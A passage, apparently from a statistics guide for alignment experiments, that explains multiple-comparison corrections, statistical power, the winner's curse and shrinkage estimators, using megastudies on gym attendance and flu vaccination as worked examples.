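Adding an intervention leaves fewer responses for each arm and, if the team corrects for multiple comparisons, makes the significance threshold stricter. The loss of responses matters more. Going from one intervention to 60 multiplies the standard error by 5.5, while the correction multiplies the minimum detectable effect by a further 1.5. Going from 20 interventions to 60 raises the threshold only from 3.02 standard errors to 3.34.

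Still, to cancel the effect of the correction, the team would need about 1.5 times as many responses with five interventions, 1.9 times as many with 20 and 2.2 times as many with 60.

The threshold becomes stricter faster when a team compares every arm with every other arm. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that stand in for survey respondents, covers 37 models, which form 666 pairs. With a sample of 100, correcting for all 666 raises the minimum detectable difference from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.48. Comparing 36 models with a single reference model would have raised it to about 0.40. In the running example, twelve arms form 66 pairs, but the team needs only the eleven comparisons with the control to learn which interventions work.

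### How false positives accumulate

A team that skips the correction keeps its power but will report more effects that don't exist. If none of its interventions works, each still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. The team should then expect one false positive among 20 interventions and three among 60. On average, half of these will look like improvements and half like harm.

When every intervention is compared with the same control, the chance of at least one false positive is about 18% for five interventions, 42% for 20 and 66% for 60. The usual formula, 1 − 0.95^k for k tests, gives 23%, 64% and 95% because it assumes the tests are independent. With a shared control they aren't, since a control that happens to score badly makes many interventions look good at once. False positives therefore tend to occur together, but their average number is the same as with independent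 tests.

Bonferroni is a little stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for this overlap. Dunnett's test, designed for several treatments and one control, uses the exact threshold. With 20 interventions, it lowers the minimum detectable effect from 10.5 points to 10.2. Holm's method also improves on Bonferroni while keeping the same 5% limit on the chance of any false positive. It tests the smallest p-value at 5% divided by k, the next at 5% divided by k − 1, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

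### Any false positive, or a share of them

Bonferroni, Dunnett and Holm limit the *family-wise error rate*, which is the probability of even one false positive among all the tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results that the team declares significant. To apply it at 5%, the team sorts its k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/k, the second with 2 × 5%/k, and so on. It finds the last p-value below its limit and declares that result and all those before it significant.

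Suppose the team tests 20 interventions, its five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the team would accept all five. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for these five are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the team would accept four. It would accept only one under Bonferroni or Holm.

*Estimating Statistical Power When Using Multiple Testing Procedures*, a guide from the American social-policy research organisation MDRC, recommends choosing between the two error rates based on the number of tests and the harm one mistake would do. Researchers running many tests may tolerate a few false positives, but with only a few tests, a single false positive is more likely to lead to the wrong conclusion, so the family-wise rate is safer.

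For a safety claim, a team should limit the family-wise error rate. Someone may deploy a model because of that claim, and if it is false, it doesn't help them that the team's other claims were true. A false discovery rate applies to a list of claims as a whole, so limiting it to 5% doesn't let a team say that the most impressive claim has a 5% chance of being false.

The false discovery rate is better suited to screening, since a false lead only leads to an unnecessary follow-up test. Suppose that 6 of 60 interventions cut the failure rate by 10 points and the others do nothing. With 197 responses per arm and a Bonferroni correction, the team would on average detect fewer than one of the six. Without a correction, it would detect three or four, along with one or two useless interventions that seemed to help. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% with Benjamini-Hochberg would do little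 better than Bonferroni here, because so few of the interventions work and the measurements are so rough. If the team accepted a rate of 20% instead, it would find about two of the six.

### Why a screen can do without strict correction

A team can leave the screen uncorrected if it retests the interventions that pass before making any claims. If all 60 interventions were useless, an uncorrected screen would pass an average of 1.5 of them as improvements. Each of these would have a 2.5% chance of again looking significantly better than the control in a new test at the 5% level. The search would then produce about 0.04 false claims on average, compared with 1.5 if the team had reported the results of the screen.

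This argument requires the confirmation to use items that played no part in the screen and, if the claim is about a training method, new training runs. Otherwise an intervention that passed the screen by luck can pass the confirmation for the same reason. Adding the screening responses to the confirmation sample causes the same problem, unless the team uses a statistical method designed for combining stages.

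The team should also correct for the number of interventions it confirms, so if it takes five forward, it corrects for five comparisons, however many it screened. With 6,000 responses for those five and a control, the corrected minimum detectable effect is 7.0 points. It was 19.3 points when all 60 were tested in one corrected experiment with twice as many responses. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a good intervention must first pass the screen, but the gap is large enough to make the two-step approach attractive.

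### Naming the primary comparisons

A correction for multiple comparisons depends on the number of comparisons, so the team has to decide which ones count before it sees the results. With eleven interventions, ten behaviours and two graders, it could make 220 comparisons with the control. If it looks at all 220 and reports the best, correcting for only the reported ones doesn't protect against false positives.

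The remedy is to specify the primary comparisons, the outcome, the test and the correction in advance. The team can still report other results, but it should treat them as exploratory suggestions for the next experiment. If it names one intervention as its primary comparison, it can test that one at the full 5% level, which lowers the minimum detectable effect from 7.5 points to 5.7.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this approach. Its primary test pooled six models, with 1,200 responses in each of two conditions, and found a difference of 12.8 points. The comparisons within single models used 200 responses per condition and had power of only 42% to 80%. They were treated as exploratory, so the analysis used no Bonferroni correction. This is reasonable as long as the main claim is about the average over the models, but the evidence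 on whether any particular model became more sycophantic is weaker.

A team with several primary comparisons can also test them in a fixed order. It tests its most promising intervention at the full 5% level and moves on to the next, again at 5%, only if the first result is significant. No correction is necessary, but if the first result isn't significant, the team can't claim anything about the other interventions, however good their results.

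Some designs with several tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. The US National Institutes of Health gives the example of a trial that counts as a success only if every primary outcome is significant. The same applies to a team that requires an intervention to reduce both sycophancy and deception, since an intervention that affects neither would pass only if both tests gave false positives. However, requiring both results lowers power. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, an intervention that reduces both will pass only 64% of the time.

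A more general argument against correcting holds when a team reports all its results and each answers a separate question. If eleven teams each tested one intervention against their own control, nobody would ask them to correct for one another's tests, so it seems odd to penalise one team for testing the same eleven together. Lee, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, note that medical researchers often consider it acceptable to leave comparisons of distinct treatments uncorrected. *When to adjust for multiplicity in cancer clinical trials* (2025) also warns against overly conservative control of false positives. The argument fails when the team picks the best result and presents it as its finding, which is what most teams with a long list of candidates intend to do.

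### The smallest effect worth detecting

A team can also start from the effect that would matter, rather than from a budget, and calculate how many responses it needs to detect that effect. *How big a sample do I need?*, a chapter in a textbook on evaluating interventions, recommends using the smallest effect of interest rather than an expected effect taken from earlier studies, because published effects tend to be too large. For a vocabulary programme, for example, a gain of half a word may be worthless and a gain of four words worthwhile.

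The smallest improvement an alignment team needs to detect depends on the drawbacks of using the intervention. A sentence in the system prompt has almost none, so a 3-point improvement might justify it. A training method that makes the model slower or less helpful might need to produce a 10-point improvement. Detecting 3 points takes about 3,700 responses per arm, so a budget of 12,000 responses covers a control and two interventions, or only one intervention if the team corrects for multiple comparisons. To detect 5 points, the same budget covers eight interventions without correction and five with it. To detect 10 points, it covers 35 without correction and 18 with it.

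If a comparison needs more items than the budget allows, the team should decide what to do before it sees the result. Burnat and Davidson forecast from a pilot that one comparison would need 884 items, and they plan either to add items or to treat the result as only suggestive.

### Several kinds of power

Power has a single meaning when a team tests one intervention, but a team testing several has to say what it hopes to detect. MDRC distinguishes the power to detect a particular effect (individual power), at least one effect (1-minimal), at least half of them (½-minimal), or all of them (complete power). *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, adds the probability that the treatments come out significantly in the order the researchers predicted.

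Suppose the team tests five interventions, each of which truly lowers the failure rate by 4.1 points. The team has an 80% chance of detecting any particular one. Allowing for the shared control, it has about a 98% chance of detecting at least one, 85% of detecting at least three, and 51% of detecting all five. A team that needs only one working fix is therefore in a better position than the minimum detectable effect suggests. A team that wants to explain which interventions work and which don't may be misled, because even five equally effective interventions will produce a mixture of significant and non-significant results almost half the time, and the team may then try to explain a difference that doesn't exist.

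These probabilities apply only if all five interventions work. If only one does, the chance of detecting it is 80%, or less with a correction. MDRC warns that researchers planning a study tend to assume that every effect they test for exists, and that some stepwise corrections lose power when some of those effects are absent.

### How common these errors are

Even well-funded medical research can neglect multiple comparisons. Two 2026 reviews of NIH-supported trials, by Moyer and colleagues and by Murray and colleagues, looked for mismatches between a trial's design and its planned sample size and analysis. According to NIH's summary, the reviews identified 12 common errors. In ordinary randomised trials, the main one was failing to account for multiple tests. In trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools, the errors also included ignoring the grouping, which is the clustering problem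 described earlier. The summary gives no counts, so it shows which errors recur but not how often.

Lee and colleagues examined 97 publicly funded UK trials with three or more arms, published between 1997 and 2024. Only 35% adjusted the sample size for the number of comparisons. Of the 90 that reported an analysis of effectiveness, 37% adjusted the analysis and 38% never mentioned the issue. Of 25 trials that used Bonferroni to set the sample size, only ten also used it to analyse the results. Not all the unadjusted trials were wrong, since nearly 90% had only three arms and there is no consensus on when to adjust. Failing to mention the issue is harder to defend, because under reporting guidelines researchers should say whether they adjusted.

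Card and colleagues compared the minimum detectable effects of popular language-processing tests with the improvements that papers claimed on them. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points to give a comparison 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6. On QNLI, which has 5,463 items, the required improvement was 0.6 points and the average claimed improvement was 1.3. Across all the claimed improvements they collected, they predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. This figure is an estimate because most of the papers reported no significance test and the calculation had to predict how often two models would agree. Studies with human raters had even less power. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating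 scale under typical noise.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, re-analyses one public leaderboard of several models. After correction for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Neighbours are the hardest models to separate, so this doesn't make the whole ranking unreliable, but a team choosing between similar interventions often has to make comparisons this close.

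Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight safety test suites and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing models takes many responses even when failure rates are only moderately low. To detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, a team needs about 4,670 prompts per arm, so 12,000 responses would cover one intervention and a control. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes only about 120 responses per arm. Showing that a rare failure stays below a fixed limit takes far fewer responses than showing that an intervention reduced it. If a model gives no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts, a team can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

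## How small samples distort rankings and the size of the best result

A team that tests several interventions usually deploys the one with the best score and reports that score as the intervention's effect. With small samples, the team may pick a weaker intervention, and whichever one it picks, the score will usually overstate the benefit.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the team divides its 12,000 responses among 20 interventions, 600 each. It needs no control to rank them. In this section, a higher score means a larger reduction in sycophancy. Each score combines the intervention's true effect with luck. The variance per response is 2,100 squared points, so the luck has a standard deviation of √(2,100/600), or about 1.9 points. Suppose also that the true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points.

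Luck averages out across all 20 interventions, but the top scorer usually owes its rank to both quality and luck, so its score is biased upward. This bias is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

The variances of the true effects and the luck add up to 4 + 3.5 = 7.5, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer appears about 5.1 points better than the average intervention, but its true advantage averages only 2.7 points. If all 20 interventions were equally good, the top scorer would still appear 3.5 points better than average.

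The table keeps the 20 interventions and varies the number of responses.

| Responses per intervention | SD of the luck | Apparent lead of the top scorer over the average | Its true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 points | 7.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 600 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 2,400 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

When samples are smaller, the top-ranked intervention tends to have a higher measured score but a lower true score. Variation between training runs has the same effect. If the 20 interventions are training methods, each trained once, and the standard deviation between runs is 3 points as before, the top method will appear 7.6 points better than average at 600 responses but will actually be 1.8 points better.

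In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two versions of the winner's curse and relate them to the loss from a wrong choice. In the example, the best of the 20 interventions has a true effect 3.7 points above average, but the team doesn't always find it. The top score exceeds the chosen intervention's true effect by 2.4 points on average (the selective winner's curse) and the best intervention's true effect by 1.4 points (the global one). The difference of 1.0 point is the *regret*, the amount the team loses by deploying its choice instead of the best intervention. Adjusting the score after the choice can't reduce the regret, because the team still deploys the same intervention.

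The broad test was still useful because the top scorer is on average 2.7 points better than an intervention picked at random, but it would be a mistake to promise 5.1 points.

### How far to shrink a score

The correction follows from the variances. Of the 7.5 squared points of variance in the scores, 4 come from true differences and 3.5 from luck. The best straight-line prediction of a true effect from a score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. Since luck is unrelated to the true effects, the covariance is just the variance of the true effects. This gives:

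**shrinkage factor = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)**

Here the factor is 4/7.5, or 0.53, so on average 53% of an intervention's distance from the mean is real. The team multiplies the top scorer's 5.1-point lead over the mean by 0.53 and gets 2.7. Likewise, the worst scorer appears 5.1 points below the mean but is truly about 2.7 below. If the assumptions hold, a 95% interval for the top scorer's true lead runs from about 0 to 5.4 points.

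In practice, the team doesn't know the true variance. It can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores, but 20 scores give only a rough answer. An error of one standard deviation in either direction would put the factor at 0.31 or 0.65. The James-Stein estimator, a standard version of this correction, computes the factor for k interventions as

**1 − (k − 3) × noise variance / sum of squared deviations of the scores from their mean**

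If the squared deviations of the 20 scores add up to 100, the factor is 1 − 17 × 3.5/100, or about 0.4. If the factor is negative, the team sets it to zero and treats all the interventions as equally good.

Shrinkage can change the ranking only when interventions have different numbers of responses, because with equal numbers it moves all the scores towards the mean by the same proportion. Suppose one intervention scores 4 points above average on 2,000 responses and another scores 6 points above average on 200. Their shrinkage factors are 0.79 and 0.28, so the best estimates are 3.2 and 1.7 points above average, and the first intervention is the better choice. Without shrinkage, the interventions with the fewest responses tend to appear at both ends of a ranking.

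### Errors of size and sign

A team that reports a result only when it is significant can overstate the effect, even if it tests only one intervention. With 1,000 responses per arm, the significance threshold is 4.0 points, so an intervention with a true effect of 3 points can pass it only when chance raises the measured effect by at least 1 point.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two measures of this problem. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The *type S error rate* (S for sign) is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign, such as a harmful estimated effect for a helpful intervention. The table gives both measures for a comparison of one intervention with a control, using the sample sizes from the earlier calculations.

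| True effect | Responses per arm | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6,000 | 95% | 1.03 | under 0.1% |
| 3 points | 1,000 | 31% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 3 points | 197 | 10% | 3.7 | 5% |
| 1 point | 6,000 | 22% | 2.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 8% | 4.9 | 9% |
| 1 point | 197 | 6% | 11 | 27% |

Testing 60 interventions and a control leaves 197 responses per arm. At that sample size, a true 3-point improvement that reaches significance will appear on average as an 11-point one. At 80% power, significant estimates average only 1.12 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and that estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

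One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people that reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The result was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio shift it by less than a point or two. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

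This calculation depends on a plausible effect size from outside the experiment. If the team instead uses its own significant estimate, which is already too large, the test looks more powerful than it was. Gelman and Carlin also object to calculating power from the smallest effect worth having, as the textbook chapter discussed earlier recommends, because the true effect may be smaller still. A team can use the smallest worthwhile effect to decide how precise a test must be to support its decision, and the plausible effect to judge how far to trust a significant result from that test.

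*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures help little in designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends bias-adjusted estimates and tests against a minimum effect instead of zero. For example, a team with 1,000 responses per arm would need to observe a drop of at least 6.0 points to show that an intervention lowers the failure rate by more than 2 points. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not usually use Type S and Type M errors himself, because he prefers not to summarise results by their significance. A team that reports every estimate, significant or not, avoids the exaggeration that comes from selecting significant results, but it still faces the winner's curse if it singles out the highest estimate.

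### A gym experiment with 54 programmes

Behavioural scientists have tried breadth in *megastudies*, large field experiments that test many treatments at once on one sample with a common outcome. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reported one on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists from 15 universities worked in small teams to design 54 four-week digital programmes that encouraged exercise. The economist Jason Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism* (2022), counted these as 53 interventions and a control. The programmes used text messages, emails and small rewards in Amazon points, and the researchers counted each member's weekly gym visits.

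Milkman and colleagues report that 45% of the interventions significantly increased visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful gave members who had missed a planned workout a small bonus for coming to the next one. Only 8% of the interventions had a significant effect that lasted beyond the four weeks. Outside forecasters could not predict which interventions would work best, and Milkman and colleagues took this as a reason to test many ideas at once. Collins objects that the forecasting exercise was too small to support that conclusion. Each forecaster rated only three interventions, and each intervention received predictions from only about five practitioners.

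Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reported that the 9-cent bonus "led to a 27% boost in gym visits". It credited another top performer, a message that most Americans exercise and that exercise is becoming more common, with a 24% boost. Angela Duckworth, one of the study's leaders, concluded that learning that exercise was becoming more popular had motivated people.

The rest of the ranking supports that explanation less. Collins compared the four programmes that told members how many Americans exercise. The message with a high and rising figure added 0.35 visits a week, while a high figure alone reduced visits by 0.03. With a low figure, however, mentioning a rising trend lowered the gain from 0.19 visits to 0.05. Only the difference between the two high-figure messages was significant. The two low-figure messages pointed the opposite way, but someone who saw only the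 winning message would not know this and would naturally credit the trend.

The arms were too small for such comparisons. They averaged a little over 1,000 people, and the smallest had 455, according to Arkansas Online's *A penny for your squats*. Collins calculates that this was enough to detect a difference of about 0.32 weekly visits with 90% power. The best programme's estimated effect was 0.40. Researchers could distinguish only 13 of the 53 interventions from any other, and the winner from fewer than half of the rest. The plan for the four messages about exercise rates had called for 3,000 people per arm.

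Megastudies are defended on the grounds that no realistic alternative can show a government which idea works best. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, point out that separate experiments can't show this because they use different people, outcomes and periods. A megastudy tests all the ideas under the same conditions, shares the fixed costs and publishes the failures along with the successes. They say it should not replace ordinary experiments for testing a single hypothesis. They also warn that the winner's curse probably inflates the top result and advise researchers to adjust it with a method such as James-Stein.

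Milkman and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of their significant results were false positives. Collins finds this believable, since people who join an exercise programme and then receive reminders and rewards probably do exercise a little more. The gym study therefore gives good evidence that such programmes work, but only weak evidence about which works best.

### Nineteen flu messages and a coin

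*Making megastudies more effective* (Bowen, Green and Simmons, 2022) reanalysed the gym experiment and two megastudies of text messages encouraging flu vaccination. The smaller text-message study tested 19 messages on patients of two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, with about 2,365 patients per arm. In the control group, 42% got vaccinated. The average message raised the rate by 2.1 percentage points and the best one by 4.6, so the best message looked more than twice as effective as the average.

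Bowen and colleagues then simulated the study with coins. Nineteen people each flip a "treatment" coin 2,365 times, and one person flips a "control" coin. The control coin comes up heads 42% of the time and each treatment coin does 44.1% of the time, so every treatment has the same true gain of 2.1 points. In 1,000 simulations, the best treatment coin beat the control by 4.0 points on average.

The winner's curse formula gives the same answer. With 2,365 flips, each flipper's result has a standard error of about 1.0 point, and the highest of 19 draws lies about 1.84 standard errors, or 1.9 points, above the mean. Adding that to the true gain of 2.1 points gives 4.0. The real winner's 4.6 points was therefore only slightly more than expected if the wording of the messages made no difference.

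Bowen and colleagues used five shrinkage estimators to estimate how much the messages truly differed. The estimators moved the messages' results 71% to 88% of the way towards the average, and the best-performing one moved them 85%. If that percentage applies to the winning message, its estimated gain falls from 4.6 points to about 2.5.

The estimators differed more on the gym study, where shrinkage ranged from 8% to 77%. Bowen and colleagues chose between them by repeatedly splitting the data in half, fitting each estimator to one half and checking how well it predicted the other. The two that shrank by 77% clearly predicted best. That much shrinkage would reduce the winning programme's gain from 0.40 visits a week to about 0.22, or from 27% to about 15%.

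The third study, which was much larger, tested 22 messages on about 680,000 Walmart pharmacy customers, and all 22 significantly outperformed sending no message. The estimators shrank the results by only 7% to 24%, and the one that predicted best shrank them by 7%. The sample was large, and the messages also really differed in effectiveness. Ten of the best 11 used reminders on several days, while ten of the worst 11 used them on a single day.

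When Bowen and colleagues analysed only the 11 multi-day messages, shrinkage rose to between 72% and 100%. The study had found that multi-day messages were a better type of message, but more than 300,000 people were not enough to show reliably which of the 11 was best.

Its organisers nevertheless recommended the top message, which told customers that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Duckworth and Milkman say that two additional studies confirmed the value of similar wording. One is the 19-message study, where the researchers could not rule out that all the messages worked equally well. Bowen and colleagues cite later research in which that study's best wording did no better than simply telling patients that a vaccine was available.

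A still larger experiment also suggests that similar messages have similar effects. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* covered more than 3.66 million pharmacy patients and found that its reminder texts varied only slightly in effect. Twenty wordings of a system prompt that all tell a model to resist pressure may differ just as little in effect, and a team would then need far more than 600 responses per wording to rank them.

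Later papers can also cite uncorrected results without the original warnings. According to Collins, the gym paper cautioned that its top effect was probably too high and needed replication. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* later cited that experiment as showing an increase of up to 27%.

### Testing whether the arms differ at all

Before naming a winner, a team can test whether its scores vary more than they would by chance alone. It adds up the squared deviations of the scores from their mean and divides the sum by the noise variance. If all k interventions are equally good, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 equally good interventions, it exceeds 30.1 only 5% of the time.

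In the example, the standard deviation (SD) of the 20 scores must exceed about 2.4 points to pass this test, while luck alone would produce an SD of 1.9. With a true SD of 2 points, the team would find a significant difference about 78% of the time. The 22 Walmart messages passed such a test, but the 19 messages in the smaller flu study did not.

A significant result shows that some interventions differ, but not that the top scorer is the best, and a non-significant result doesn't show that they are all equal. If the squared deviations add up to 100, the test statistic is 28.6, just short of significance, but the James-Stein factor is still 0.4. The team should then report small estimated differences with wide uncertainty, because the result doesn't justify concluding that there is no difference.

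### Intervals for a winner

For the top scorer, an ordinary 95% confidence interval also contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. If 20 interventions are equally good, the rate is only 60% (0.975^20). If their true effects have an SD of 2 points, as in the example, it is about 80%.

*Projection intervals* solve this by widening all the interventions' intervals so that, 95% of the time, every one of them contains its true effect. The winner's interval is then valid however the team chose the winner. For 20 interventions, the team can use the Bonferroni threshold of 3.02 standard errors. The interval for the top scorer's lead over the average would then run from −0.5 to 10.7 points, instead of 1.4 to 8.8.

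*Conditional intervals* contain the true effects that would fit the observed score when it is compared only with results in which the same intervention came first. They can become extremely long when the runner-up is close. *Hybrid intervals* limit that length by combining the conditional method with a very wide projection interval, but their guarantee is weaker. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that they have the correct coverage on average over everything the team might have selected, but not for each particular winner.

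Bowen and colleagues applied these methods to the gym study. The ordinary interval for the winning programme had a lower limit of 0.20 extra visits a week, or one every five weeks. The projection interval reduced that limit to 0.07 visits, or one every 14 weeks. The hybrid interval extended to −0.03, so it included a small decrease in visits. For the best Walmart message, all three methods gave nearly the same lower limit.

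These intervals may also be wider than necessary. *Valuing Winners* found the hybrid method too conservative in simulations. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), hybrid intervals don't return to the ordinary width even when the winner clearly stands out. That paper's method concentrates precision on the winner and keeps intervals reasonably tight for close competitors. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the selection. They report shorter intervals than existing methods and winners almost as good as those chosen by highest score, and they list models on leaderboards among the possible uses.

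Which correction to use depends on the purpose. Berman and colleagues compared several in simulations, including *cross-fitting* and a bootstrap correction. Cross-fitting selects a winner on one part of the data, measures it on the other, and then swaps the parts. The bootstrap correction resamples the data to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's score, then subtracts that amount. Cross-fitting estimated the winner's true effect with the least bias when the arms were similar, but the uncorrected score was best when they differed greatly. No correction beat the uncorrected scores for choosing which arm to deploy.

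Corrections also add variance. A company deciding whether to replace a well-tested default may get a less biased estimate that is too uncertain to justify the change. An alignment team with a good standard recipe could face the same problem. If the team has kept enough of its budget, it can avoid the bias altogether by retesting its choice on fresh data.

### When shrinkage misleads

The shrinkage factor assumes that the true effects form a single bell curve. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the results are sensitive to such assumptions, perhaps especially when researchers have selected the winner. They propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to make the method more robust.

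Suppose that 19 of the 20 interventions do nothing and one lowers the failure rate by 10 points. The true effects then have a variance of about 5, nearly all of it from the one good intervention, so the usual shrinkage factor is 5/8.5, or 0.59. If the good intervention scores exactly 10 points, the team will shrink it to about 6, which understates its effect by more than two standard errors. Shrinkage will also leave 59% of the chance differences among the other 19 interventions, for which the right factor is zero.

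This can happen even though the James-Stein estimator is more accurate than the raw scores overall. Its guarantee covers the total squared error across all the interventions, so better estimates for the ordinary ones can outweigh a worse estimate for the exceptional one that a team searching for a rare breakthrough cares most about.

A plot of the scores usually reveals the problem. A score of 10 points is more than five standard errors from zero, so luck would almost never produce one among 20 interventions. The team can then use a more flexible estimator that doesn't assume a bell curve, as Bowen and colleagues did for the Walmart study. They found two clusters, one near the average of the single-day messages and one near the average of the multi-day messages. Shrinking every estimate towards the overall average would have understated the difference between the two types.

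If a team's interventions fall into types, such as data changes and system prompts, it can shrink each score towards the average for its type. Each type needs enough members for this to work, since the average of three scores is itself noisy. The team should define the types before the test, because once it has seen the scores of 20 interventions, it could almost always find some feature that the top few share.

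### Reporting a group of leaders

A team that can't identify the best intervention can still rule some out. With 600 responses each, the difference between two interventions has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a 5% significance test can't separate two that score within about 5.2 points of each other. The top scorer in the example is 5.1 points above average, so the test can't distinguish it from about ten of the 20 interventions. Correcting for the 19 comparisons would make that group larger.

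A group of ten, identified from 12,000 responses, still lets the team choose the member with the fewest drawbacks. The team can also report the group's overall performance, which depends less on luck than any single result does. On average, the five highest scorers will appear 3.3 points better than the mean of all 20 but will actually be 1.8 points better.

The members of such a group may not be equally good. An intervention that scores 5 points below the leader is much less likely to be the best than one that scores half a point below it, even if a significance test can't distinguish either from the leader. The team should therefore publish the shrunken estimates and their intervals alongside the group, so that a reader who has to choose one intervention can favor those more likely to be the best.

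## Choosing how many interventions to test

In the examples so far, the number of interventions was fixed. A team that draws up its own list can choose the number, and the best choice depends on how much the interventions differ, the resources each takes to make, and whether the team can adopt several or only one.

### The expected gain from the top scorer

Suppose that the team has plenty of ideas and no reason to prefer any of them, and that the true effects follow a bell curve. The team tests k interventions, splits the 12,000 responses equally among them and adopts the one with the best score.

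As in the previous section, the top scorer's apparent lead over the average candidate is the expected maximum of k draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (SDs), times the SD of the scores, √(true variance + noise variance). Multiplying that lead by the shrinkage factor, true variance/(true variance + noise variance), gives the expected true lead:

**expected gain = (expected maximum of k standard normals) × true variance / √(true variance + noise variance)**

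A standard normal is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. In the example, the noise variance with k interventions is 2,100 × k/12,000, or 0.175k squared points. Each added intervention therefore adds noise to every score. It also raises the expected maximum, but by less each time. The table assumes that the true effects have an SD of 2 points. Its last column covers the case where making each intervention also uses money that could have paid for 300 responses.

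| Interventions | Responses each | Expected maximum | Expected gain | Expected gain with a fixed cost of 300 responses per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,400 | 1.16 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1.63 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 600 | 1.87 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 200 | 2.32 | 2.4 | over budget |
| 200 | 60 | 2.75 | 1.8 | over budget |

Without the fixed cost, the best number of interventions is about 20, but any number from 12 to 40 gives a gain within 0.15 points of the maximum. A team can therefore choose within that range for other reasons. It might prefer 12, for example, because the larger samples would also give a more precise estimate of the winner's effect.

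The spread of the true effects matters more. If their SD is 1 point, the team should test about 10 interventions and can expect to gain 0.9 points. If the SD is 4 points, the team should test about 50 and can expect to gain 7.2 points. When interventions differ a lot, the team can tell good ones from bad ones with even a small sample of each, so it can spread the budget over more of them.

A larger budget also favors testing more interventions. With an SD of 2 points and 48,000 responses, the best design tests about 50 interventions with 960 responses each. That is four times the original budget, split across 2.5 times as many interventions with 1.6 times as many responses for each. The expected gain rises from 2.7 points to 3.6.

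All these gains are relative to the average candidate, which could be worse than making no change. If the average candidate raises sycophancy by 3 points, adopting the top scorer from the best design will on average leave the model slightly more sycophantic. A team that isn't confident in its candidates therefore needs a control arm, so that it can tell when to adopt nothing.

### The fixed cost of another arm

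Training, debugging and setting up an intervention take up the same amount of the budget no matter how many responses the team then collects. If that amount equals F responses, each of the k interventions has 12,000/k − F responses left, and the noise variance becomes 2,100/(12,000/k − F).

When F is 300, the best number of interventions falls from about 20 to about 12. Twenty interventions would use half the budget before the team graded any responses, and forty would use all of it. At one cent per response, 300 responses cost $3, a little more than two of the short training runs priced earlier. At $100 a run, one run would cost as much as 10,000 responses, and the team could train only one model. Staff time can have the same effect, since an hour spent writing and checking an intervention may cost as much as several thousand responses.

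Variation between training runs favors testing more interventions. Suppose the team trains each intervention once and the run-to-run SD is 3 points, as before. More responses can't reduce this noise, so the team gains less by concentrating them on a few interventions. If training used none of the budget, the best number to test would rise to about 40, although the expected gain would be only 1.9 points. If training each intervention used the equivalent of 300 responses, the best number would be about 17.

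### When a few ideas are far better than the rest

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) argues that the number of A/B tests a company should run depends on how common very large effects are. An A/B test is an online experiment that shows different versions of a product to different users. Very large effects, good or bad, almost never occur under a bell curve but are much more common in a distribution with fat tails.

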